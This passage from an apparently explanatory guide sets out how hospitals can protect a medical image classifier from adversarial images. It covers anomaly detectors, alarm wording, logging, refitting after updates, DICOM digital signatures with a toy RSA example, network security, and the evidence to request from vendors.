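2. It decodes the file, applies the brightness window and resizes the image.
3. The classifier processes the resulting pixel values, and the detector takes its feature vector from the same run.
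4. If the anomaly score is below the threshold, the software releases the diagnosis. If not, it withholds the diagnosis and sends the scan to a radiologist.

If the detector used its own decoder, it might round or crop the image differently from the classifier. An attacker could exploit this with a file that the classifier gets wrong but the detector doesn't flag. Sharing one run between the detector and the classifier also saves computing time.

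When the software withholds its result for a flagged scan, a radiologist must still be able to open the image at once, because the patient may have an urgent condition. On a triage list, the scan should keep at least its normal place. If the withheld result is "urgent", the hospital may prefer to move the scan up the list anyway, since reading a healthy scan early does less harm than diagnosing a collapsed lung late.

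The hospital also has to decide what happens if the detector fails. The simplest rule is to treat a missing score like an alarm, so the software gives no result and the radiologist reads the scan as usual. A lasting failure could leave the whole department without AI support, so the system should alert technical staff immediately. The FDA recommends weighing benefits and risks when deciding whether a security event should affect a device's normal functions.

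An attacker might deliberately trigger the detector by making small changes to hundreds of scans, which could fill the review queue without changing any diagnosis. A hospital should therefore plan for a day with ten times the usual number of flags and know who has the authority to switch the detector off.

### What the radiologist sees

When the detector flags an image, the message on screen should read: "The software flagged this image as unusual and has given no result. Please read the scan as usual." It should not say that the scan is fake, because almost every alarm comes from a clean image. A warning about tampering could distract the reader from the patient, and repeated false warnings would teach staff to ignore them.

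Radiologists should record their own reading before they see the classifier's withheld diagnosis. If the image is adversarial, the attacker chose that diagnosis, and seeing it first could influence the radiologist. If the two disagree, that is a reason to check the file more closely.

The next steps depend on what the reader and technical staff find:

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| Poor positioning, blur or an implant explains the flag | Report the scan, repeat it if necessary, and log the cause |
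| Other scans from the same machine also score high | Tell technical staff, who check for a new scanner setting or update |
| The image looks ordinary and the withheld diagnosis disagrees with the reader | Compare the file with the original on the scanner |
| The pixel values differ from the original without a known reason | Preserve both files and call the security team |

The sender should not see the anomaly score. A dishonest clinic could use it to keep adjusting an image and resubmitting it until it passed. Even an "accepted" or "held" result gives the clinic some information, so an insurer should limit repeat submissions and check for several nearly identical images of the same patient.

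### What to log

A useful log lets someone reconstruct each decision. For every scan, it should record the time, the source of the file, the versions of the classifier and detector, the score, the threshold and the decision. For flagged scans, it should also keep the original file, the withheld diagnosis, the reviewer's finding and the time of the final report.

The system should log the detector's score for every scan, not just the flagged ones. Staff need the scores of ordinary scans to monitor drift, and an attack discovered later may have scored just below the threshold. The FDA recommends storing security logs away from the device, in a form that other software can analyse. With separate storage, an intruder who takes over the classifier cannot easily erase the logs.

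The log contains patient data, so staff should have access only to the parts they need.

### Refitting after every change

A detector can fail when the classifier changes, as the *GraphRectify* experiments showed. Changes in image decoding, resizing or windowing can also make it fail, because they alter the values the classifier receives.

The classifier and detector should therefore share one release number, and the software should refuse to combine mismatched versions. Each release needs these steps:

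1. Lock the new classifier and decoding software.
2. Run the stored clean images through them and refit the detector.
3. Set a new threshold on separate calibration patients.
4. Measure false alarms on recent clean scans, including each main subgroup.
5. Compute new attacks on the new classifier and repeat the test grid and informed attacks.
6. Run the new pair silently beside the old one before switching over.

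Reusing stored adversarial images can make the fifth step too short. Those images were made with the old classifier's gradients, so on the new one they behave like attacks made on a substitute model, and many may no longer change the diagnosis. Rerunning them is still a useful quick check, but a good result does not show that the detector can catch attacks designed for the new classifier.

The hospital should keep the previous release, its threshold and its results. If false alarms jump after an update, staff can restore that release and its threshold rather than raise the current threshold until the alarms stop.

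### Digital signatures

A digital signature can show that a file has changed, however small the change and regardless of its effect on the feature vectors. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them, as Levy and colleagues note.

The scanner computes a hash, a short number that in practice changes whenever any part of the signed data changes. It then combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to sign a different file.

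Here is a toy version of one common method, RSA. The hash is 7, the private key is 27, the public key is 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 55. The scanner computes

7²⁷ mod 55 = 28

and attaches 28 as the signature. The receiving computer calculates

28³ mod 55 = 7

which matches the hash of the file. If an attacker alters one pixel and the hash becomes 12, the signature still gives 7, and the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

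The signature shows only that nobody changed the data after signing. If a dishonest clinic alters an image before signing it, or an intruder controls the scanner, the image will still pass the signature check. The FDA likewise states in its guidance that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not their validity.

Several practical details decide whether signatures help:

- The signature must cover the pixel values, since a DICOM signature can cover selected parts of a file.
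- The receiving software must check it just before analysis. A signature that nobody checks protects nothing.
- The hospital needs a rule for unsigned files, because an attacker can simply delete a signature.
- Compression or removal of patient details can break a signature without any attack. The system that makes the change has to check the old signature and add its own, so it must be as secure as the scanner.

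Many older scanners may not support signing. A hospital could start by signing files at the first computer it controls, which would leave only the link from the scanner to that computer unprotected. An ordinary checksum can't replace a signature, because an attacker who changes a file can compute a new checksum for it. The FDA warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, a common type of checksum, because they catch accidental errors but not deliberate changes.

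### Network security

Levy and colleagues argue that hospitals have an advantage over most users of image classifiers because a hospital's imaging network can be a closed system, whereas a self-driving car has to accept whatever its camera captures. They advise administrators to encrypt traffic, keep systems updated and put more effort into securing the network and its computers than into detecting attacks.

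That is sound advice for a hospital that analyses its own scans. It is less helpful to an insurer or a remote reading service, which has to accept files from outside. The three protections also cover different points in an image's path:

| Where the change happens | Digital signature | Network security | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the scanner, or at a dishonest clinic before signing | Does not reveal it | Stops some intruders, but not the clinic | May flag it |
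| Between signing and analysis | Reveals it | Makes it harder | May flag it |
| In the software's memory, after the signature check | Does not reveal it | Makes it harder | May flag it, if it receives the altered values |

Of the three defenses, only the detector might catch a clinic altering its own images. It is also weakest in this case, because the clinic controls the image completely and has time to prepare an informed attack. A signature check is much stronger against changes made between signing and analysis, and it raises far fewer false alarms, so a hospital with a limited budget should start with signature checks.

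### Evidence a hospital should request

Before buying or switching on a detector, a hospital should ask the manufacturer for:

- the intended use, including which patients, scanners and types of image it covers;
- the exact versions of the classifier, decoder, detector and threshold in the study, and any differences from the product on sale;
- the hospitals, dates and numbers of patients behind each result, with confirmation that no patient was in both the fitting and test data;
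- the false-alarm rate on consecutive clean scans at outside hospitals, before and after local recalibration, with 95% confidence intervals;
- the same rate by age, sex, race, scanner and disease, with the number of patients in each group;
- the classifier's accuracy on all patients and on the scans that passed, and the share of diseased and healthy patients whose scans the detector held back;
- missed diagnoses after review, waiting times for flagged patients, and extra staff time per 1,000 scans;
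- the success rate, detection rate and harmful-miss rate for each attack, with perturbation sizes in grey levels;
- the results against informed attackers, what those attackers knew, and the date of the test;
- the protocol and results of any prospective study, or a plain statement that there is none;
- the regulatory approval that covers the detector, any authorised change plan, and the settings the hospital may adjust;
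- the procedure for refitting and retesting after each update, and for returning to the previous version;
- a sample log entry, the wording of the alarm, and what the software does when the detector fails;
- the software bill of materials, the contact for reporting security weaknesses, and the way the product handles signed, unsigned and wrongly signed files;
- a silent trial on the hospital's own consecutive scans, long enough to include at least 1,000 patients and every scanner in use.
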